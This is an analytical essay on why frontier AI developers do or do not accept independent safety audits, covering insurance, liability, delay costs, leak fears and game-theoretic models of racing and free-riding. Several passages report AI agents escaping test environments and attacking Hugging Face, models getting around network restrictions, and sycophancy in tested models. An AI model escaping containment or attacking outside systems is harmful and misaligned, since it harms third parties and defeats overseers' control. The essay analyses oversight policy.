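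But the amounts are small. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions, though they gain from high estimates because they sell this cover. If, for illustration, a $50 million policy cost 5% of its limit and an audit earned a 20% discount, the developer would save $500,000, which is too little to persuade any developer to open its laboratories to auditors.

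The shortage of insurance cover is hard to fix because many AI losses may happen at the same time. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same night. If thousands of businesses rely on one model and it fails, they may all claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company but not this kind of simultaneous failure, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. An audit can make such a failure less likely, but if one happened, insurers would still face all the claims together. Anthropic warns its investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

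Insurance can discourage a company from looking for faults. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem reported internally. Sacks meant this as a way to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement. But directors who know they could lose their cover over a written warning also have a reason not to commission a review that might produce one.

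### Legal exposure

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public by claiming to use secure test environments and robust monitoring. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separate cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

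The state makes two legal claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one, each defendant would owe $200,000. If each person OpenAI misled counted as one, a million people would bring each defendant's penalty to $2.5 billion. The court-ordered changes may matter more, since an order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could slow the whole business.

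An auditor with enough access could have checked whether the test environment was secure and whether anyone was watching it. If it was insecure or unwatched, OpenAI could have fixed the problem or stopped making the claim. If the auditor had approved the arrangements and the agents had escaped anyway, OpenAI would have had independent evidence that it had taken care. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of evidence among the benefits of an audit.

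OpenAI already uses outside scrutiny in its defence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company said it was being singled out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Those reports came after the hack, so they may help OpenAI show that it was open, but they can't show that it was careful beforehand. California also disputes OpenAI's openness, accusing it in the complaint of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted documents.

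An audit can also hurt a company in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. A critical audit report is a dated external warning, so the legal part of *S* is positive for a developer that expects to pass or is willing to fix what the auditor finds, but may be negative for one that intends to release its model on schedule regardless.

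The threat extends beyond OpenAI. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that models have got around network and test-environment restrictions. At the least, the California suit gives every developer a reason to raise its estimate of *L*.

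### Investors and staff

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make capital cheaper, because investors charge more for risks they can't assess. Anthropic's IPO casts doubt on this. Of the prospectus's 335 pages, 93 describe risks, including the possibility that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available. When investors are this eager, an audit can hardly improve the terms much. It might do more for a weaker company, or after a fall in the market.

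A company's own audits also can't address part of the risk that worries investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. An accident at a rival would therefore hurt Anthropic too, however well it had done in its own audits.

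Audits might also help a developer keep its staff, some of whom joined because they worried about AI. Experienced researchers are scarce, so preventing even a few departures could be worth a lot. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. But there is little sign that an audit would have prevented that resignation. Someone who thinks the whole AI race is reckless is unlikely to stay because an auditor has confirmed that the company follows its own procedures. An audit seems more likely to reassure staff who doubt their own employer's safeguards.

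### Where private demand worked before

Anthropic's prospectus had to include accounts checked by an outside auditor. American law has required this since the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but most large companies were already paying for audits by then. The economist George Benston found that accountants audited 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, and 94% by 1934. The audits behind the later figure were not all purely voluntary, because the exchange announced in January 1933 that companies applying for a listing would need audited accounts.

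The demand for audits came from shareholders and banks, who couldn't watch the managers spending their money. Managers who wanted cheap capital therefore had a reason to let an accountant check the books. In 1917 the Federal Reserve Board published a guide to auditing balance sheets, partly because banks wanted statements they could trust before they lent. Benston's percentages show how many companies had an auditor, but they don't measure how thorough the audits were. Managers could limit what the auditor examined, and the law later set common rules and extended audits to the remaining companies. Even so, a share above 80% is far more than voluntary demand has produced in AI.

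With Underwriters Laboratories, demand came from fire insurers. Electric lighting was new in the 1890s and badly made equipment set buildings alight. Insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and the next year he opened a small testing laboratory with their money. Manufacturers submitted their products and paid to have them tested. Insurers could then refuse to cover buildings with untested equipment, or charge more. A label on the product let a shopkeeper or a building inspector recognise a tested lamp without knowing anything about electricity. Brundage and colleagues take Underwriters Laboratories as evidence that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it. (One of the paper's co-authors works for UL Solutions, the laboratory's commercial successor.)

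Several conditions that helped in both cases are weak or absent in AI.

| Condition | Company audits before 1933 | Underwriters Laboratories | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want proof bear the loss | Yes: shareholders and lenders | Yes: fire insurers | Partly: the worst harms may fall on strangers |
| Past losses allow a price | Roughly, from defaults | Yes: many separate fires | Little history, and losses may come together |
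| The thing tested stays the same | Past accounts do not change | A design changes slowly | Developers update models often |
| There is a shared idea of a pass | Developing accounting practice | Electrical codes | New and disputed standards |
| Buyers can go elsewhere | Many companies seek capital | Many manufacturers | A few developers lead |

Private demand for audits disappears almost entirely if a developer has no outside customers. Suppose a company uses its strongest model only for its own research, including research into better AI. *R* is zero because there is no buyer to convince. There is also no product to insure, and investors may know little about what the model can do. In the illustrative figures above, such a company falls under the second case and turns down the audit, even though a model in heavy internal use can still escape, or help a thief who steals it.

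The more of a model's value comes from internal use, the longer its developer can wait before showing it to anyone outside. This situation is becoming less hypothetical. Anthropic has thousands of paying customers, but Zvi reads its prospectus as describing a business plan that depends on "closing the loop", with AI systems that build their own successors.

Legal liability is the incentive most likely to influence a developer with no customers. California's suit concerns experimental models that OpenAI was running internally, and its public nuisance claim is about danger to everyone with a computer on the internet, whether or not they are OpenAI customers. If the courts accept that claim, a developer without customers would still face a large *L*.

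## What does an audit cost the developer that goes first?

The illustrative audit in the last section cost $25 million. Every developer that lets auditors in pays for staff time and the engineering for secure access, and usually faces some delay. The first developer to do it also runs risks that later ones largely avoid. Auditors may use methods that don't work properly yet, and may expose faults that its rivals share but nobody has looked for. Secrets may reach competitors. Whatever the developer concedes may also become the minimum people expect of it from then on.

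### Staff time and secure access

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' own account of the shared costs. Re-running a company's full set of tests takes substantial time and computing power. Assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original tests, from exact prompts to scoring rules, which companies often find hard to supply. Some tests also depend on trade secrets, or on infrastructure that the company can't share securely.

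The Forum's members have an interest in describing scrutiny as burdensome, but even an ordinary outside test takes considerable preparation. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide written for outside assessors, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to review and approve what METR published.

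Embedded evaluation demands more of the developer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to the broadcaster CNA. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. The researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

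OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the outside evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own authority, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

Supervising the researchers probably cost OpenAI little. If each researcher had a full-time escort paid $1 million a year, the escorts' time over the 16 working days came to about $140,000. Longer projects cost more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. Escorts at the same rate would cost a little over $2 million, which is still small for a company of OpenAI's size.

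The scarcer resource is the time of the engineers and researchers who know the systems well enough to answer questions, because the company also wants them to build the next model. It is hard to predict how much of their time an audit will take. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two groups had to point out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

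### What three weeks of delay would cost

Delay can cost far more than escorts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch's figures, that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026 and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

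Suppose an outside audit takes three weeks and starts when the model is finished, and the developer holds the release until the audit ends. If rivals keep to their own schedules, the model loses three of its seven weeks in the lead, or about 43%. The same delay would have shortened GPT-4's lead by about 6%.

A developer can reduce the loss by arranging the tests differently, sometimes at the expense of what the results are worth.

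| How the outside testing fits in | Delay to release | Share of a seven-week lead | What the results lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks on the finished model | 4 weeks | 57% | Nothing, if the company releases that version |
| Three weeks on the finished model | 3 weeks | 43% | Nothing, if the company releases that version |
| Three weeks on the finished model, two of them alongside other release work | 1 week | 14% | Little, if the model doesn't change meanwhile |
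| Three weeks on an earlier version, then three days on the final one | 3 days | 6% | Late changes get only a quick check |
| Three weeks on an earlier version only | None | 0% | The released model may behave differently |

Testing a model while the company prepares servers, writes documentation or runs its own evaluations makes the results only slightly less valid. Validity falls more if the company is still training the model or adjusting its filters during the tests.

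How much they can learn from an earlier version depends on the question. If that version falls far short of a dangerous ability, a few more weeks of training probably won't close the gap. METR's assessment of GPT-5 considered whether incremental further development could pose risks, which makes a conclusion more likely to hold after small changes. Findings about refusals or honesty are less likely to hold, since late training can alter both. Brundage and colleagues warn that even findings about the final version can become misleading within days or weeks.

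The 43% probably overstates the competitive damage, because it is based on how long a single model leads, and a developer's lead can last longer than that. On Epoch AI's list of successive frontier models, OpenAI's o3 is followed by OpenAI's own o3-pro. Many releases never take the lead, so they have none to lose. The frontier also advances only about 0.8 index points in three weeks, at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. That is a tenth of the average gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). The gap has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a closed model released three weeks late would typically still be more than three months ahead of the best open-weight ones.

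The financial cost of delay depends on how much the new model would add to sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $630 million a week. If a new model raised that by 5%, a three-week delay would forgo about $94 million in sales, or $42 million after computing costs at the ratio used in the last section. That is more than the $32 million gain from the illustrative audit that customers rewarded. A one-week delay would reduce the loss to $14 million. If the model added only 1% to sales, a three-week delay would cost about $8.5 million. Whether the same audit makes or loses money therefore depends on how well the company schedules it and how much better its new model is.

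An audit delays a developer's release, but the delay hurts its competitive position mostly when its rivals don't wait too. If all developers held their models back for three weeks, their leads over one another would stay about the same.

### Shrinking test periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety-testing time for its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change reckless and said this was the time for more caution.

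When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. That answer is relevant if better procedures have replaced slow ones, and automated tests can do in a day some of what once took people weeks. But a framework doesn't give outside testers a way to fit a month's work into a few days.

METR's experience partly supports the Financial Times's account. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before release and ran what it called preliminary evaluations. For GPT-5, a few months after the story, it had four weeks. Very short periods returned for at least some testers in 2026, when SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. These cases involve different testers asking different questions, so they don't establish a clear trend, but they do show that OpenAI can give testers four weeks.

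OpenAI spent six months on safety testing before it released GPT-4, which is more than three times as long as the median lead at the top of the index now lasts. No other developer led the index in 2023, so OpenAI had time to wait. A developer that tested a model for six months today would probably see several rival models overtake it before release.

### When only one company has been examined

People learn about one company from an audit, but nothing about its rivals. Suppose buyers think each of two developers has a 30% chance of a serious hole in its monitoring, and auditors then find one at the first developer. The buyers' estimate for that developer jumps to 100%, while their estimate for the other, which nobody has examined, may stay near 30%. Once the first developer repairs the hole, it may well be the safer of the two, but only buyers who trust the repair will think so. The news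 that came out of the OpenAI pilot in October had this problem, with independent evidence of weaknesses but only the company's word for the fixes. Inviting the auditors back to confirm the repairs would be a fairly cheap way to limit the damage.

Developers can also avoid the comparison by being evaluated together. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models, as described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreaking tests aimed at their trained-in safeguards. Models from both companies showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user. But these models were already public, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased one. METR's risk assessment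 of early 2026 went further by covering four developers' internal models in the same exercise, so none of them had to go first.

Evaluators take the threat of bad publicity seriously. According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings, but if a developer's discomfort can influence a report before the developer has objected to anything, the public is worse off too.

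Auditors also try out their methods on the developer that goes first. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on METR's choices of method. Such an unsettled measurement can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the developer's engineers may spend days working out whether an odd result comes from the model or the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results. Later developers can expect better methods, which the first developer's staff will have helped debug.

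### How a concession becomes the minimum

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let in outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. By the end of the month, independent evaluation was one of four measures in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with leading AI executives.

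On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. A year earlier this would have looked remarkably open. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but he measured them against Altman's promise of employee-level access and judged that they fell short.

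A cautious company lawyer could conclude that it is safer to promise little, or to label any offer a pilot. OpenAI's arrangements with METR and Redwood in July and with Apollo in November were both labeled pilots. The label is reasonable for a new arrangement, since both sides are still learning, but it also makes it easier to offer less next time.

### Fear of leaks

Developers worry that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. The Indian Express cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict editorial control over publications as recently as 5 October 2026 because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right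 to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

Confidentiality terms control what evaluators publish. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as Zvi quotes it, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect a lot of confidential material while letting readers know roughly where the gaps are.

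Auditors can't simply forget what they have seen, which is the reason for physical and professional separation. In the METR and Redwood pilot, escorts and company devices make it harder to copy files. The companies and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. They also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share directly.

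Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people hired to break into a company's computers and report how they did it). The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a useful training trick might fit in one sentence and few organisations can do this work, so an evaluator who learns the trick may well be working in a rival's office next year. Rules that keep evaluators away from rivals also reduce the number of skilled people available in a field that has too few.

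Evaluators may need some of the same information that rivals would value, because it explains how the model works. How a developer trained a model to reason, for example, could be a trade secret and also evidence of whether the model's chain of thought can be trusted. Confidentiality rules can't fully separate trade secrets from the evidence evaluators need, so the two sides are likely to disagree over redactions even when both act in good faith.

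No outside evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a frontier developer's secrets to a competitor. This is only modestly reassuring, because deep access is new and a company might not disclose a leak. Two events in 2026 come close to such a case, in different ways.

Each account given to an outside evaluator is another one the developer has to protect, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted METR and Redwood to use OpenAI's devices. In April Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. According to AI Central's *A week of new models*, someone had reportedly used a contractor's credentials to get into the systems of a vendor that was not a safety evaluator.

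The other event was OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In October the company defended the dismissals, saying that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports an accusation that material went to an outside AI safety organisation, but says that the reports identify neither the material nor the recipient. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press'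 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even in OpenAI's account, the alleged leak went to a safety organisation, and there is no report that a competitor received anything. The dispute does show another disadvantage of going first, which is that a company that invites evaluators before it has clear rules on what staff may tell them risks either losing secrets or making staff too afraid to talk. Staff silence badly weakens an audit that relies on interviews.

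### What the first developer gains

The first developer to be audited can benefit from setting a precedent. The White House Accord is one page long and doesn't specify how independent reviews should work, so people who write detailed rules later will probably look at existing arrangements. A developer with a working programme can argue from experience about which access is practical and which redactions are reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum's reports already draw on the lessons of early adopters. Anthropic's pledge may be a burden to Anthropic, but it also put pressure on its main rival to accept a similar one.

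This influence has limits. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A developer that goes first with much weaker terms may succeed only in giving its critics something to criticize.

The experience is more certain to be useful. A company has to write a setup guide for outside assessors only once, and by June 2026 OpenAI could update its earlier answers to METR's questionnaire instead of writing them from scratch. As a hypothetical example, if preparing for the first audit costs $10 million and each audit costs another $3 million, the first costs $13 million but the average over five is $5 million. Preparing early also gives a developer time to find out which records it never kept and which systems it can't safely open, before a law or a large customer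 sets a deadline. Its rivals learn some of this too, through published reports and experienced evaluators.

Standing out is the least durable advantage. Altman matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access almost at once. In practice, Anthropic stood out for about a month, until OpenAI began its own programme. That is long enough to get some favourable coverage and perhaps a few recruits, but large companies take much longer to choose a supplier.

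## Why do competition and free-riding hold adoption back?

Accepting audits would disadvantage a developer much less if every other developer accepted them at the same time. No company would fall behind its rivals during a three-week test, and none would be the only one with published faults. But developers have two reasons not to act together.

Free-riding discourages audits because a developer benefits when its rivals' audits prevent accidents that would damage the whole industry, whether or not it pays for an audit of its own. Competition discourages them too, because an unaudited developer can gain an advantage over an audited rival, for instance by releasing earlier and winning its customers.

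### Two developers and one audit

Two developers of equal size, A and B, each decide whether to accept an audit. The units are arbitrary.

- An audit costs the developer 6 and brings it 2 in private benefits.
- It also lowers losses from accidents and bad publicity by 3 for each developer, since the public tends to blame the whole industry.
- If only one developer accepts an audit, the other takes sales worth 2 from it.

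If both developers accept an audit, each pays 6, gains 2 privately, and gains 3 from its own audit and 3 from its rival's, for a total of 2. If only A accepts, A pays 6, gains 2 privately and 3 from its own audit, and loses 2 in sales, for a total of −3. B pays nothing, gains 3 from A's audit and gains the 2 in sales that A loses, for a total of 5. The table gives A's result first.

| | B accepts an audit | B refuses |
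|---|---|---|
| **A accepts an audit** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A refuses** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and 5 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −3 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Whatever B does, A gets 3 more by refusing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

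A penalty of more than 3 for refusing an audit reverses the result. At 3.5, a developer whose rival accepts gets 1.5 by refusing, which is less than 2. If its rival refuses, it gets −3.5 by refusing too, which is worse than −3. (If the authorities catch only half of those who refuse, the penalty has to be above 6.)

Now suppose that customers don't switch. A developer that accepts alone pays 6 for an audit worth 5 to it, so it gets −1, while its rival free-rides, getting 3 and paying nothing. A penalty above 1 is then enough, so free-riding accounts for 1 of the original penalty threshold of 3, and competition for the other 2.

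Cheaper audits work as well as penalties. If the cost falls from 6 to 2.5, a developer whose rival accepts gets 5.5 by accepting and 5 by refusing, and a developer whose rival refuses gets 0.5 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Any cost below 3 makes accepting the better choice whatever the rival does. Laws can impose the penalty, and shared standards or testing facilities can lower the cost.

Which obstacle matters more depends on the kind of audit. A short test that runs alongside other release work costs a developer few sales, so free-riding is the main obstacle. If an audit delays a release by a month, competition probably matters more. This fits the developers' record fairly well, since they have deepened testers' access more than they have lengthened testing periods.

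### When refusing becomes embarrassing

Suppose instead that a developer loses 4 if it refuses an audit that its rival has accepted, because customers and officials suspect it has something to hide. Its payoff as the only unaudited company falls from 5 to 1. The other payoffs stay the same.

Each developer now does best by copying the other. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A still does better by refusing, which gets it 0 instead of −3. There are two stable outcomes, both accepting and both refusing, because in each case neither developer can gain by changing its decision alone. Both developers would prefer to accept audits together, but they can remain stuck refusing them.

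Whether each accepts then depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that B accepts, A should accept when 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, so A must be more than 75% confident that B will accept.

B can give A that confidence by promising to accept an audit if A does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A had no reason to believe such a promise, because B could get 5 instead of 2 by breaking it. Now B would get 1 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. A can also go first and let B follow, but A may lose a lot while it waits. If the payoffs are annual and B takes a year to follow, A loses 3 and needs another year and a half of joint audits to make that up.

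Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators looks more like this version of the game than like the prisoner's dilemma. But a pledge demands much less of a company than an audit does. The embarrassment of refusing must also lower a company's payoff by more than 3, or the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. An effect that large is far from certain, since buyers learn little from a company's silence.

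### How a race wears down precautions

In the game, a developer either accepts an audit or refuses it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how far competing teams would cut their precautions if each could choose any level. Their model doesn't include audits, but an audit that delays a release is the kind of precaution they had in mind.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it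 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

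*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
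|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, teams in the model take fewer precautions when they know each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut precautions that far. An auditor who publishes detailed capability results could in principle add to this problem, but public benchmarks already show developers roughly where their rivals stand.

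Extra teams raise the risk in most cases. They don't when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model describes a single race with a finish line, in which only the winner's precautions matter and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a system that doesn't win the race can still do damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The model's prediction that precautions are weakest when teams are close together is more useful, because the lead in frontier AI changes hands often.

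### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. They look for ways to solve this problem, and define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that do this can still compete on everything else. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Brundage later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

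They compare the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, as the 75% calculation above does, and derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The table applies these conditions to the version of the audit game in which refusing is embarrassing. The last column shows how much confidence a developer needs in its rival after a one-point improvement.

| Condition | What it means for audits | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
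|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect their rivals to accept audits | None | Still 75%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains more when all accept | 2 to 3 | 60% |
| Low exposure | Accepting alone costs less | −3 to −2 | 67% |
| Low advantage | Refusing alone pays less | 1 to 0 | 60% |
| Shared downside | Everyone suffers more when all refuse | 0 to −1 | 67% |

Trust does not solve the original prisoner's dilemma. Even a developer that is certain its rival will accept an audit does better by refusing, with a payoff of 5 instead of 2. Meetings and joint statements can therefore help developers that already want to match each other, but where a developer still does better by refusing, the payoffs have to change.

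Audits can build trust. Askell and colleagues point out that when a company gives others evidence of its intentions and actions, they become more willing to cooperate, which makes the company more willing too. Distrust can build up in the same way. Rivals, like the public, can't see inside a developer's laboratory, so without outside verification they may assume the worst and cut their own precautions.

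They also ask why drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. As a result, a company gains less by cutting corners and loses more if the whole industry does.

### Why the theory may be too gloomy

Frontier AI has few leading developers, and small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a member of a small group may value a shared benefit so much that it contributes more than its share. In the audit game, a developer would accept an audit whatever its rival did if the audit cut its own losses by more than 6, instead of 3. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found some support for Olson's argument among American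 chemical companies. Large companies and well-known ones, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were more likely to join its voluntary safety programme.

But the group of frontier developers is larger than it looks, because it includes the developers of the best open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and these models are well within that limit. Several of their developers disclose no outside testing.

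Developers also face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B play the original game every year, and each refuses all further audits once the other has refused one. A developer that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps accepting gets 2 a year. If the chance that the game continues for another year is at least 60%, accepting is at least as good as cheating. Askell and colleagues note that looking at a single round therefore makes the problem seem worse than it is.

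This depends on rivals noticing quickly. If B takes two years to find out that A's "audit" was a formality, the chance of continuing has to be about 77%. It also depends on future rounds resembling past ones. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make development more like a single round, because a company that expects to leave its rivals far behind has little reason to fear their retaliation.

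Concern for reputation should also encourage adoption, since a company that plans to deal with customers and regulators for decades has reason to protect its name. But much of the reputation at stake is shared across the industry, so a careful company can't protect it alone.

The game also assumes that companies make a clear and deliberate choice about whether to cooperate. Askell and colleagues concede that, in practice, cooperation is a matter of degree and it may be unclear whether a company has kept its side of an agreement. A developer might also underinvest in safety unintentionally, and the threat of retaliation would do little to prevent that.

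### Anthropic's change of policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised that, even if it had to act alone, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. It dropped that unconditional promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry recommendations were Anthropic's own commitments in the old policy. Anthropic still promises at least its existing level of protection against chemical and biological misuse.

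Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, which it describes in almost the same terms as Askell and colleagues. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

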